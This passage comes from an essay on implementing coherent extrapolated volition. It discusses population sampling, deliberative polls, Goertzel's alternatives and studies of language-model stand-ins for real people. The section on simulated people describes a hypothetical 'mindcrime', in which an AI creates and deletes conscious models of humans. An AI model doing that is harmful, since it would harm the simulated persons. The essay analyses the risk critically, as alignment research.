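The deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is something close to a sampled extrapolation with real people, applying "knew more" and "thought faster" on a very small scale. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring those people together, usually for a weekend, to read balanced briefings, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. The participants then answer the same survey again. Fishkin claims that the second set of answers shows what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to learn and discuss.

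People's opinions can change, and how they change depends partly on whom they talk to. In eight polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a weekend meeting of more than 500 voters from across the United States. Republicans and Democrats moved closer to each other, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie, 2007) reports the opposite effect among 63 people in Colorado who discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met in separate groups, and the liberals became more liberal and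 the conservatives more conservative. An AI that sorted simulated people into discussion groups would therefore partly determine what they came to want.

Citizens' assemblies meet for months instead of a weekend, and governments have sometimes put their recommendations to a referendum.

| Assembly | Members | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, new voting system (2004) | 160 | 95% | 58% in 2005, 39% in 2009 |
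| Ontario, new voting system (2007) | 103 | 92% | 37% |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage (2013) | 100 | 79% | 62% |
| Ireland, abortion (2017) | 99 | 64% | 66% |

The Irish abortion result is a close match, although the two votes were on slightly different questions. In the other three cases the assembly was much keener than the public, by up to 56 points, and chance can't explain gaps that large. The members may have been keener because they had learned things most voters hadn't, in which case the assembly may be the better guide to what an informed public would want. They may also have grown attached to a result they had spent months working on. Telling these two explanations apart would require putting an entire electorate through the same months of study. The members were also not quite a random sample. A third of those who considered same-sex marriage were politicians, and in British Columbia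 fewer than one in ten of the people invited said they were interested. A simulated sample would avoid the low response rate, because nobody in it could decline.

The two Canadian assemblies come nearest to a replication. Both considered how their province should elect its legislature and studied the same main alternatives. British Columbia's assembly voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. Ontario's voted 94 to 8 for a mixed system, which tops up local seats from party lists. Someone who treated British Columbia's members as independent draws would have put support for the single transferable vote at 91% or more, with 99% confidence, and might have expected Ontario's members to agree. The provinces differ, so this isn't a clean test, but the result fits the view that one assembly is one draw, however united its members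 are.

### Whether a fair procedure may leave people out

In the full calculation, each person's wishes count for one part in 8.3 billion. In a random sample of 2,650 people, each person has about one chance in 3.1 million of counting for one part in 2,650, so their average weight is the same. Nobody has an advantage, including the programmers. This mattered to Yudkowsky, who thought programmers deserved no larger vote than other people. He joked that he would choose the AI's random seeds by rolling thirteen dice and then auction the dice on eBay. Thirteen dice have 13 billion possible results, enough to pick one person out of everyone alive.

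The objection to sampling is that having an equal chance of being considered is not the same as being considered. Arbital's argument for including infants and uncontacted tribes was that the living shouldn't be ignored merely because they are powerless. A random sample gives everyone the same chance of inclusion, but a sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly include no one from an uncontacted tribe. A defender of sampling can answer that the AI still aims at what everyone wants and uses the sample only to estimate it, just as people keep their vote when a pollster doesn't phone them. The strength of this answer depends on how much people's wishes converge. If reflection brings nearly everyone to the same conclusions, any few thousand people would give the same result, and those left out lose nothing. If people's wishes still differ after reflection, some of those left out will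 have wishes that nobody in the sample shares, and the answer doesn't hold for them.

*Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel, 2005) supposes that very intelligent minds might settle into a small number of stable outlooks, and that a person's surroundings might determine which one they reached. Goertzel was uncomfortable with letting the most common outlook take everything. One alternative was to divide the universe, giving each outlook resources in proportion to the chance that a random mind in random surroundings would reach it. Sampling works well for this rule when shares are large. If one outlook had a 3.2% share, a figure Goertzel used, about 85 of the 2,650 people would reach it, and the estimate would be accurate to within 0.9 percentage points. An outlook with a share of one in ten thousand would probably be missing from the sample and get nothing. Goertzel's own objection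 to the plan was that none of the outlooks might want the universe divided.

Sampling wouldn't work if each person were to get their own wish, because the AI would then need a model of every individual. A correspondent urged Yudkowsky to give minorities such power, at least over themselves. Yudkowsky refused to build it into the first program because, he said, a collective decision can later give power to individuals, but a world already divided among individuals has no way to reverse the division. He also worried about infants, whose own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into human adults. He accepted the risk that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and suggested a safeguard called a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off. If humanity did choose individual rights, the AI would have to model everyone, though perhaps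 not for decades and perhaps with their help.

### Predicting the result without running it

An AI might also predict the outcome of the reflection without simulating any of it. Similarly, a formula gives the sum of the first million whole numbers, 500,000,500,000, without adding them one by one. Some predictions about people are nearly as easy. For example, Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred has never seen a paperclip or heard of the solar system, but he would certainly not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

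Christiano's indirect normativity describes a person thinking in ideal conditions with no time limit, but the AI only has to estimate, as well as it can, where that thinking would lead. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a world as the judgement Christiano would reach about it after idealised reflection. Estimating that judgement instead of simulating the reflection could save nearly all of the computing, and the estimate could improve as the AI became more capable. One drawback is that the judgement belongs to one person or a small group instead of humanity. Another is that there may be no formula for where a person's thinking leads, and without one the AI's estimates could be badly wrong.

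Using such estimates to choose a plan makes their errors worse. If an AI considers a thousand equally good plans and its estimate of each is off by a random amount, the plan it ranks highest will look better than it is by about 3.2 times the typical error. An AI that searched through billions of plans would tend to find the ones it had overrated most. The simulated reflection would have been a check on these errors, so an AI that skips it needs another way to check its estimates.

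Goertzel's later proposal, *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, drops the reflection and looks only for one consistent set of goals and beliefs that fits the evidence and is close, on average, to what people hold now. If a million numbers describe each person's goals and beliefs, comparing one candidate set with everybody's takes 8.3e15 operations, and comparing a billion candidates takes 8.3e24, a tenth of what the sample of 2,650 needs. Checking for consistency could be harder. A hundred yes-or-no beliefs have about 1e30 possible combinations, and in the worst case no known method is much better than trying a large share of them, although real problems are usually easier. Goertzel thought programmers could build a prototype in 2010 using simple software agents with goals and beliefs written as logical statements. To apply the method to humanity, he wanted harmless brain scans, which he thought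 might arrive within a few decades.

The method gives up most of what makes CEV attractive. If most people are wrong about something now, the result will probably be wrong too, except where the evidence is clear enough to outweigh their opinions. Goertzel suggested counting only the views that people hold in a reflective mood, which would leave out rage and mania, but he admitted that this falls far short of the deep reflection Yudkowsky had in mind. He also thought CEV took something away from people. In his version of Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to marry Susie and the AI works out that a wiser Fred wouldn't, but Goertzel argued that part of being Fred is finding that out for himself.

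Goertzel left open whether to add up each person's distance from the candidate set or to raise the distances to some power first. A high power gives most of the weight to the people furthest away. This protects small minorities, but a sample that missed them could then give a very different answer than the whole population would.

Goertzel's 2005 proposal is a middle course between simulating people and adding up their present views. Humanity would build an approximate extrapolator, study its results together, and then build another to extrapolate the people who had learned from the first. People could begin to trust the answer when several rounds in a row gave nearly the same one. This would save computing because each extrapolator could be crude and living people would do much of the reflecting. But it would take far longer. If each round took ten years, for example, about three billion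 people would die over five rounds.

Agreement between rounds is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Suppose the first extrapolator is 16 points off. If each round halves the error, successive answers differ by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and when they differ by 1, the latest is within 1 point of the truth. If each round removes only 1% of the error, the first two answers differ by just 0.16 points but are still nearly 16 points off. Goertzel had seen a related problem in experiments with a reasoning program. When it repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time, it sometimes ended up very far from where it started, even though a consistent set of beliefs was close by.

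Yudkowsky would object to letting people study the results. He guessed a CEV that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm, because people should develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine what theirs will be. Repeated extrapolation might then converge because people had begun to agree with the machine. Goertzel saw the involvement of living people as the main attraction, but he called the whole idea science fiction and thought accurate extrapolators would be much harder to build than superhuman AI.

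### Simulated people as persons

Question 5 began as a worry about the simulated people themselves. In his 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky points out that an AI looking for the most accurate model of a human may end up with a model detailed enough to be a person. Such a model of Yudkowsky, if asked who it was, would say that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to be conscious. Bostrom uses "mindcrime" for the harm an AI could do by creating conscious beings inside its own thinking and mistreating them.

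According to Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an AI's model of a human could matter morally even if it isn't the same person as the original, or isn't human. If the model is a person, it can suffer, and erasing it after use would be murder. *Mindcrime* lists extrapolated volition among the proposals that call for detailed models of people. The number of victims could be far larger than the number of people alive, because an AI might test many versions of each person and discard the ones that fit the evidence badly.

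Sampling reduces this harm in the same proportion as it reduces the computing. The reference case would create 8.3 billion possible persons, while a sample would create 2,650, who would each live for a year, or about 33 human lifetimes in total. But if the AI tried a thousand versions of each person in the sample, the number would rise to 2.65 million. The AI could avoid killing them by storing every model instead of deleting it, and it could also make sure that all of them are happy. At 2 petabytes each, the 2,650 models would need 5.3 million terabytes, or about $80 million of hard drives at $15 a terabyte. Keeping them happy could distort the extrapolation, since people who are never unhappy may not come to want what real people would.

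Some think the harm to the simulated people is small enough to accept. Arbital lists the option of ignoring it until humanity spreads between the stars, on the grounds that the whole future is worth far more than those people could lose. But it also warns against even temporarily tolerating this harm, which it calls mindcrime, because an AI might do a huge amount of it while working out how to stop.

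The alternative is to use only models that are certainly not persons. Yudkowsky proposed a test with two possible answers, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It could answer "don't know" for many harmless programs, as long as it never cleared a person. The test is hard to write because it would have to clear some programs complex enough to predict human beings. If it forbade one kind of detailed model, the next most accurate kind might well be conscious too. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on the Arbital entry, adds that the test could create a person while examining a complicated program.

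An AI that obeyed such a test probably couldn't use whole brain emulations, so the 8.3e25 FLOP figure would no longer apply. It could still use coarser models, or reason about ranges of possible people without simulating any of them. Yudkowsky thought the restriction might make individuals harder to predict while leaving the population predictable. He was more worried that it might bias the results, or stop the AI from predicting what people would decide about particular questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. Arbital points out that asking an AI what humanity would say about that after a thousand years of thought seems unusually likely to make it create conscious simulations to find out.

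## Experiments with language models as stand-ins for people

An AI that could not emulate human brains would need a much cruder model of each person. Researchers already have one kind, a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) prompted or trained to answer as a particular person would. This stand-in requires only a record of things the person has said or chosen, not a brain scan. It takes far less computing than an emulation, and researchers can compare its answers with the person's own.

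### The price of a year of inner speech

Language models handle text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. To estimate a year of reflection in tokens, we have to assume how much text a person's thinking amounts to. If everyone talked silently to themselves for 16 hours a day at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of ordinary speech, each person would produce 192,000 tokens a day, or about 7e7 a year. For 8.3 billion people, that is about 6e17 tokens a year. This assumption overcounts words, since few people talk to themselves without a pause, but it leaves out thinking in pictures, feelings or habits.

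DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a Chinese language model that anyone can download. It takes 20 to 30 billion FLOP to generate one token, according to the Korean article *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시* in OhmyNews. At 25 billion FLOP per token, generating a year of inner speech for everyone would take about 1.5e28 FLOP, or 1/18,000 of the reference case. All the world's AI chips, running at peak speed, could do this in two days. Generating fifty years of inner speech for everyone in each of 300 histories would take 2.2e32 FLOP, slightly less than one year of the reference case.

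The table prices the same year of thought at what sellers charged for output tokens in late 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens | One person | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $35 | $290 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.60 | $42 | $350 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $1,400 | $12 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $2,800 | $23 trillion |

The DeepSeek price is the off-peak rate from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, and peak rates are double. The other prices come from Libnanews' *Costs of AI*, which lists official prices as of 10 November.

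Using language models as stand-ins cuts the cost by a much smaller factor than it cuts the computing. The chips for the reference case would cost about $42 trillion, only 120 times as much as the DeepSeek tokens. An operation bought as tokens costs about 150 times as much as in the chip estimate, which assumed chips working at full speed for five years. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory, as they do in brain simulations, and the seller must also pay for staff, buildings and idle hours.

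Model prices change quickly. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 five weeks later. By November its successor cost $0.50. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, the output price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from about $0.11 to $0.60 within ten days in November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). The cost of modelling everyone could therefore range from about $60 billion to $350 billion, depending on the day of purchase.

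Simulating a person's memory could cost more than simulating their thinking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can process at most a million tokens at once, which at this rate is about five days of inner speech. Anything older would have to be summarized. Rereading a full million tokens once every waking hour, or 5,840 times a year, would cost about $18 per person per year if the seller had kept the processed text in its cache, at $0.003 per million tokens, but about $880 if it had to process the text afresh, at $0.15.

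### Predicting one person's answers

The best-known test of stand-ins for particular people began in 2024. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. They recruited 1,052 American adults whose mix of age, sex, race, region, education and party matched the country's. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they did the tests again.

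Park and colleagues then gave the model what a participant had said and asked it to answer as that person. They withheld the answers they were scoring it on and dropped survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with other questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correct on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
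| Opus 5.5 with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The retest score in the last row is the usual benchmark, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Researchers often divide a stand-in's score by the retest score, and 72.8% divided by 79.5% gives a relative accuracy of 92%. Someone who knew nothing about the person and gave the most common answer to every question would get a relative accuracy of 75%. The best version of Opus 5.5 covers about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to the retest score.

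The retest isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy either. A person who picks "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" otherwise will match their own earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whereas a model that always says "agree" will be right 80% of the time. The bigger problem for CEV is that a retest counts any change of mind over the two weeks as noise, while CEV is about how people's minds would change.

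Much of the gain comes from having more information about the person. A standard statistical method with no language model scored 72.6%, almost the same as Opus 5.5, when Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. The interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten scored questions and some basis for guessing about four in ten. Cutting 80% of the interview lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

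On the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share with or entrust to others, the stand-ins did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stand-ins' choices were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for that guess and 0.21 for people's own second attempts. The stand-ins too often chose whatever would earn the most money. They were therefore better at predicting what people say about themselves than how people treat others at some cost to themselves, and CEV depends on both.

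### Weaker results on new questions

*Digital twins* is the commercial name for stand-ins for particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested them on mostly unpublished questions, so that the model couldn't have seen the results in its training data. They ran 19 studies on 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Each twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

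The accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Giving the model 500 answers about a person therefore improved its accuracy by 0.014.

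The twins did somewhat better at ranking people. The correlation between twins and humans on a question averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean they fell in exactly the same order and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.15 for models that had only demographic facts and 0.08 for models that had no information about the people.

Some of the difference from Park's results comes from the measure. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's 2024 study calculated its correlation across all of each person's answers. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that people like holidays more than taxes, which is true of nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, so the model has to predict who likes holidays more than other people do. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey resembles the other surveys that Park's participants had filled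 in, and people's answers to similar questions tend to be correlated.

The twins' average answers to a question were off by about 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual distance between one person's answer and the average). Peng and colleagues estimate that asking about ten real people would be as accurate. Even 8.3 billion twins would still only be about as accurate as ten people, because most of the error is common to all of them. This is a serious problem for an AI trying to learn what humanity thinks. If 80% of people agree with something, an estimate with a 99% chance of being within two percentage points takes answers from about 2,650 independent people.

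The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. CEV acts only where people's wishes agree, so if a method made people look more alike than they are, the AI would act on agreement that doesn't exist.

Another approach is to train the model on behaviour instead of describing a person to it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, did this with Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, meaning that they continued its training on this data (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). The resulting model, Centaur, predicts some participants' choices well, including those of people whose data was left out of the training. Binz and colleagues present it as a candidate for a unified theory of how people think.

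*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a theory of behaviour that doesn't propose how people reach their decisions. It would probably fit any data with a regular pattern, including data that didn't come from humans. A good forecaster doesn't need a theory if the future resembles its data, but it does need one to predict people who have reflected for fifty years and no longer resemble anyone in the data. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, though Centaur's older underlying Llama model and the format of the questions may partly explain this.

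### A billion agents from ten thousand profiles

Simulations of whole societies usually save computation by sharing it between similar people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier projects, AgentSociety, with more than 10,000 simulated people, and OASIS, with up to a million. In OASIS, many actions don't involve a language model, and only some of the people are active at any time.

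*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Light Society, a program that simulated how opinions spread through a network of a billion people. Each simulated person agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral on statements such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected fifth were influencers. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the influencers tried to sway everyone they were linked to.

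Asking a language model about every encounter would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced it in three steps:

1. They took 10,000 profiles of real people from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and gave each profile to about 100,000 simulated people.
2. For each statement, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decide the outcome of about 400,000 encounters, and trained a small neural network to imitate its decisions.
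3. They used this network to fill in a table of every possible encounter, which comes to 10,000 influencers × 10,000 listeners × 3 opinions × 3 opinions, or 900 million entries.

After that, each encounter took one lookup. The language model handled about one encounter for every 2,500 people in the simulation.

An earlier paper, *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024), uses the term "LLM archetypes" for the general idea, in which a language model answers for one typical person and many similar people share the answer. The paper warns that archetypes may miss differences between individuals.

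CEV would need far less computing power if it modeled archetypes instead of individuals. A year of inner speech for 10,000 archetypes would take about 1.8e22 FLOP, just over half of what the reference case allows for a single person, and would cost about $420,000 at DeepSeek's off-peak price. But each archetype would represent 830,000 living people, none of whom would affect the result as an individual. An archetype for Korean women in their thirties with a degree is also the kind of summary that performed poorly in Peng's study, where demographic facts gave little information about how one person differed from another.

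In five runs of Light Society with different random seeds, the shares holding each opinion differed by less than a hundredth of one percent. Chance therefore matters little once the table is fixed, but this doesn't show that the table is right. The choice of method matters far more. Guan and colleagues tried five kinds of small model on the unemployment statement, and the models' rates of opinion change differed from Gemini's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points. Anyone extrapolating to all of humanity would also have to choose the language of discussion, which can affect the result. When the simulated people discussed short videos in French instead of Chinese, the share who changed their minds fell from 30% to 25%.

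The paper does compare some of its agents' behaviour with that of real people. In a bargaining game where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other can refuse, the agents offered 41 on average, within the usual human range of 40 to 50. But nobody has measured how a billion real people's opinions spread under these conditions. Guan and colleagues say the results should be treated as hypotheses to test, and that simulated populations shouldn't replace human participants.

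### Changing their minds

CEV requires modelling how people's wishes would change as they learn and argue. Three studies published in 2026 compared language-model stand-ins with real people who had heard arguments and either changed their opinions or kept them.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used survey data from America in One Room, the 2019 weekend when Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. They built a stand-in for each of the 526 participants from 13 facts about that person, asked it the survey questions, gave it balanced briefings on the issues and asked again. Five questions measured hostility to the other party on a scale from 0 to 10.

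| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The people became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's stand-ins became more hostile, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and those of the other three models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the people did. The comparison is imperfect because the people also spent a weekend talking to one another, while the models only read a briefing. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the stand-ins of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the human change. Stand-ins can therefore appear to change their minds just because they are asked twice with some text in between.

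Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, on a deliberative poll about whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. In 2017 the government surveyed a panel of citizens, gave them study materials and then brought them together for three days. Among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the materials and 59.2% at the end.

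Jang and colleagues built 498 stand-ins from the records of real respondents to the first survey and ran them through the same stages in groups of six. Each record included only age, sex, province, occupation and party. Initial support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of discussion, with all six models, most stand-ins favored stopping the reactors, whereas most of the real panel favored finishing them. Support among GPT-6 Luna's stand-ins fell from 69.5% to 45.0%.

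In a related experiment on eight other Korean policy questions, the transcripts looked like good discussions, in which the simulated speakers gave reasons, replied to one another, stayed respectful and often changed sides. Jang and colleagues then reran the experiment with each speaker seeing only its own previous remarks. With five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before, so the speakers had mostly not influenced one another. In the reactor poll, stand-ins were less likely to change sides when told that an argument came from another participant than when given no source. When told that they had made the argument themselves, between 81% and 93% changed sides.

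A simulation of people growing up together, as one clause of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) describes, could produce millions of pages of dialogue while each stand-in drifted towards the text its underlying model tends to produce in open-ended conversation. Simulating more people would then take more computing power without adding information.

The models had also been exposed to the real poll's result, since all six correctly named the winning side when the researchers asked them directly, with no person to imitate. They still didn't reproduce that result in the simulation, and giving the reactors a made-up name changed little.

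A much larger set of real changes of mind comes from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that alters it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the writer's view and one that hadn't. They asked eight models to take the writer's place and judge whether each reply would change their view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors may be unavoidable, because whether a reply persuades someone can depend on their mood that day.

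However, the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the people. Human writers were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. This error is worse for an extrapolation than a random one, because people who reflect for years would probably change most when they met ideas from outside their own way of thinking, and stand-ins seem to give those ideas too little weight.

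### No answer key

Nearly all of these tests measure how well models predict what people say now, and the few that look at change cover a single message, a weekend or three days. On familiar survey questions, the best stand-ins predict a person's answer about as well as other survey data allow. They are much weaker on new questions and costly choices, and none has matched how a group of people changed after discussion. CEV depends on what people would want after a year of thought, or fifty years, and nobody has checked a prediction of that.

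As with brain emulation, the prediction can't yet be checked against the person who has done the reflecting, because that person doesn't exist yet. But an emulation would at least copy the parts that make a person change, so if it worked for a week, there would be some reason to trust it for a year. A stand-in may predict next week's answers because people's answers rarely change in a week, in which case its success is very little evidence that it can predict their answers years later.

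As a partial check, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it what a group of real people would think in 2020, and compare its answers with surveys that followed those people over the thirty years. This would be a harder test than any so far, but it would only test whether stand-ins can predict how opinions change over decades of ordinary life. Some of that change comes from ageing, fashion and bad news, and a person's later opinions may be no wiser than their earlier ones. If a stand-in's answer differed from the person's actual views in 2020, researchers couldn't tell whether it was a mistake or what the person would have concluded with more knowledge and time.

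### Why better models might close the gap

Park's results are the main reason for optimism. Adding the interview and survey answers raised Opus 5.5's score by 12 points over demographics alone and roughly halved seven of the eight distortions measured, including the tendency to make people too much alike. Fine-tuning a much smaller model on other participants' answers reduced the distortions further. One failure that Peng's group had found was that a twin resembled the unprompted model more than its human. Park and colleagues found the same failure in stand-ins that had only demographic facts, but not in those that also had the interview and survey answers, which matched the person 73% of the time and the unprompted model 64%.

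Collecting richer records of everyone would be expensive but possible. Park's participants received $60 each for the interview and first round of tests. At that rate, interviewing everyone alive would cost about $500 billion, more than the cost of the tokens for a year of inner speech. Infants can't be interviewed, though, and CEV includes them.

Newer models have helped less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues got no better twins with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-4.1. According to them, Park's 2024 version reported a relative accuracy of 85% from interviews, and the equivalent figure with Opus 5.5 is 87%, although the questions may not be exactly the same. Jang's six models included two from the GPT-6 family, but all six were still 23 to 31 points from the public's answers on average on the Korean policy questions. On ChangeMyView, the newest OpenAI model did best and the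 oldest worst, but they differed by only five percentage points.

Fine-tuning looks more promising because it trains the model on examples of what researchers want it to predict. For decades, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies have recorded people's opinions before and after discussion, and researchers could train stand-ins on some of these records and test them on others. If a model trained on weekend discussions accurately predicted the results of assemblies lasting months, that would be the first real evidence that stand-ins can extrapolate. There are no examples of fifty years of reflection to train on, so a better model would have to reason about what people would conclude. Its makers would have to decide whether to believe its answer without any human answer to compare it with.
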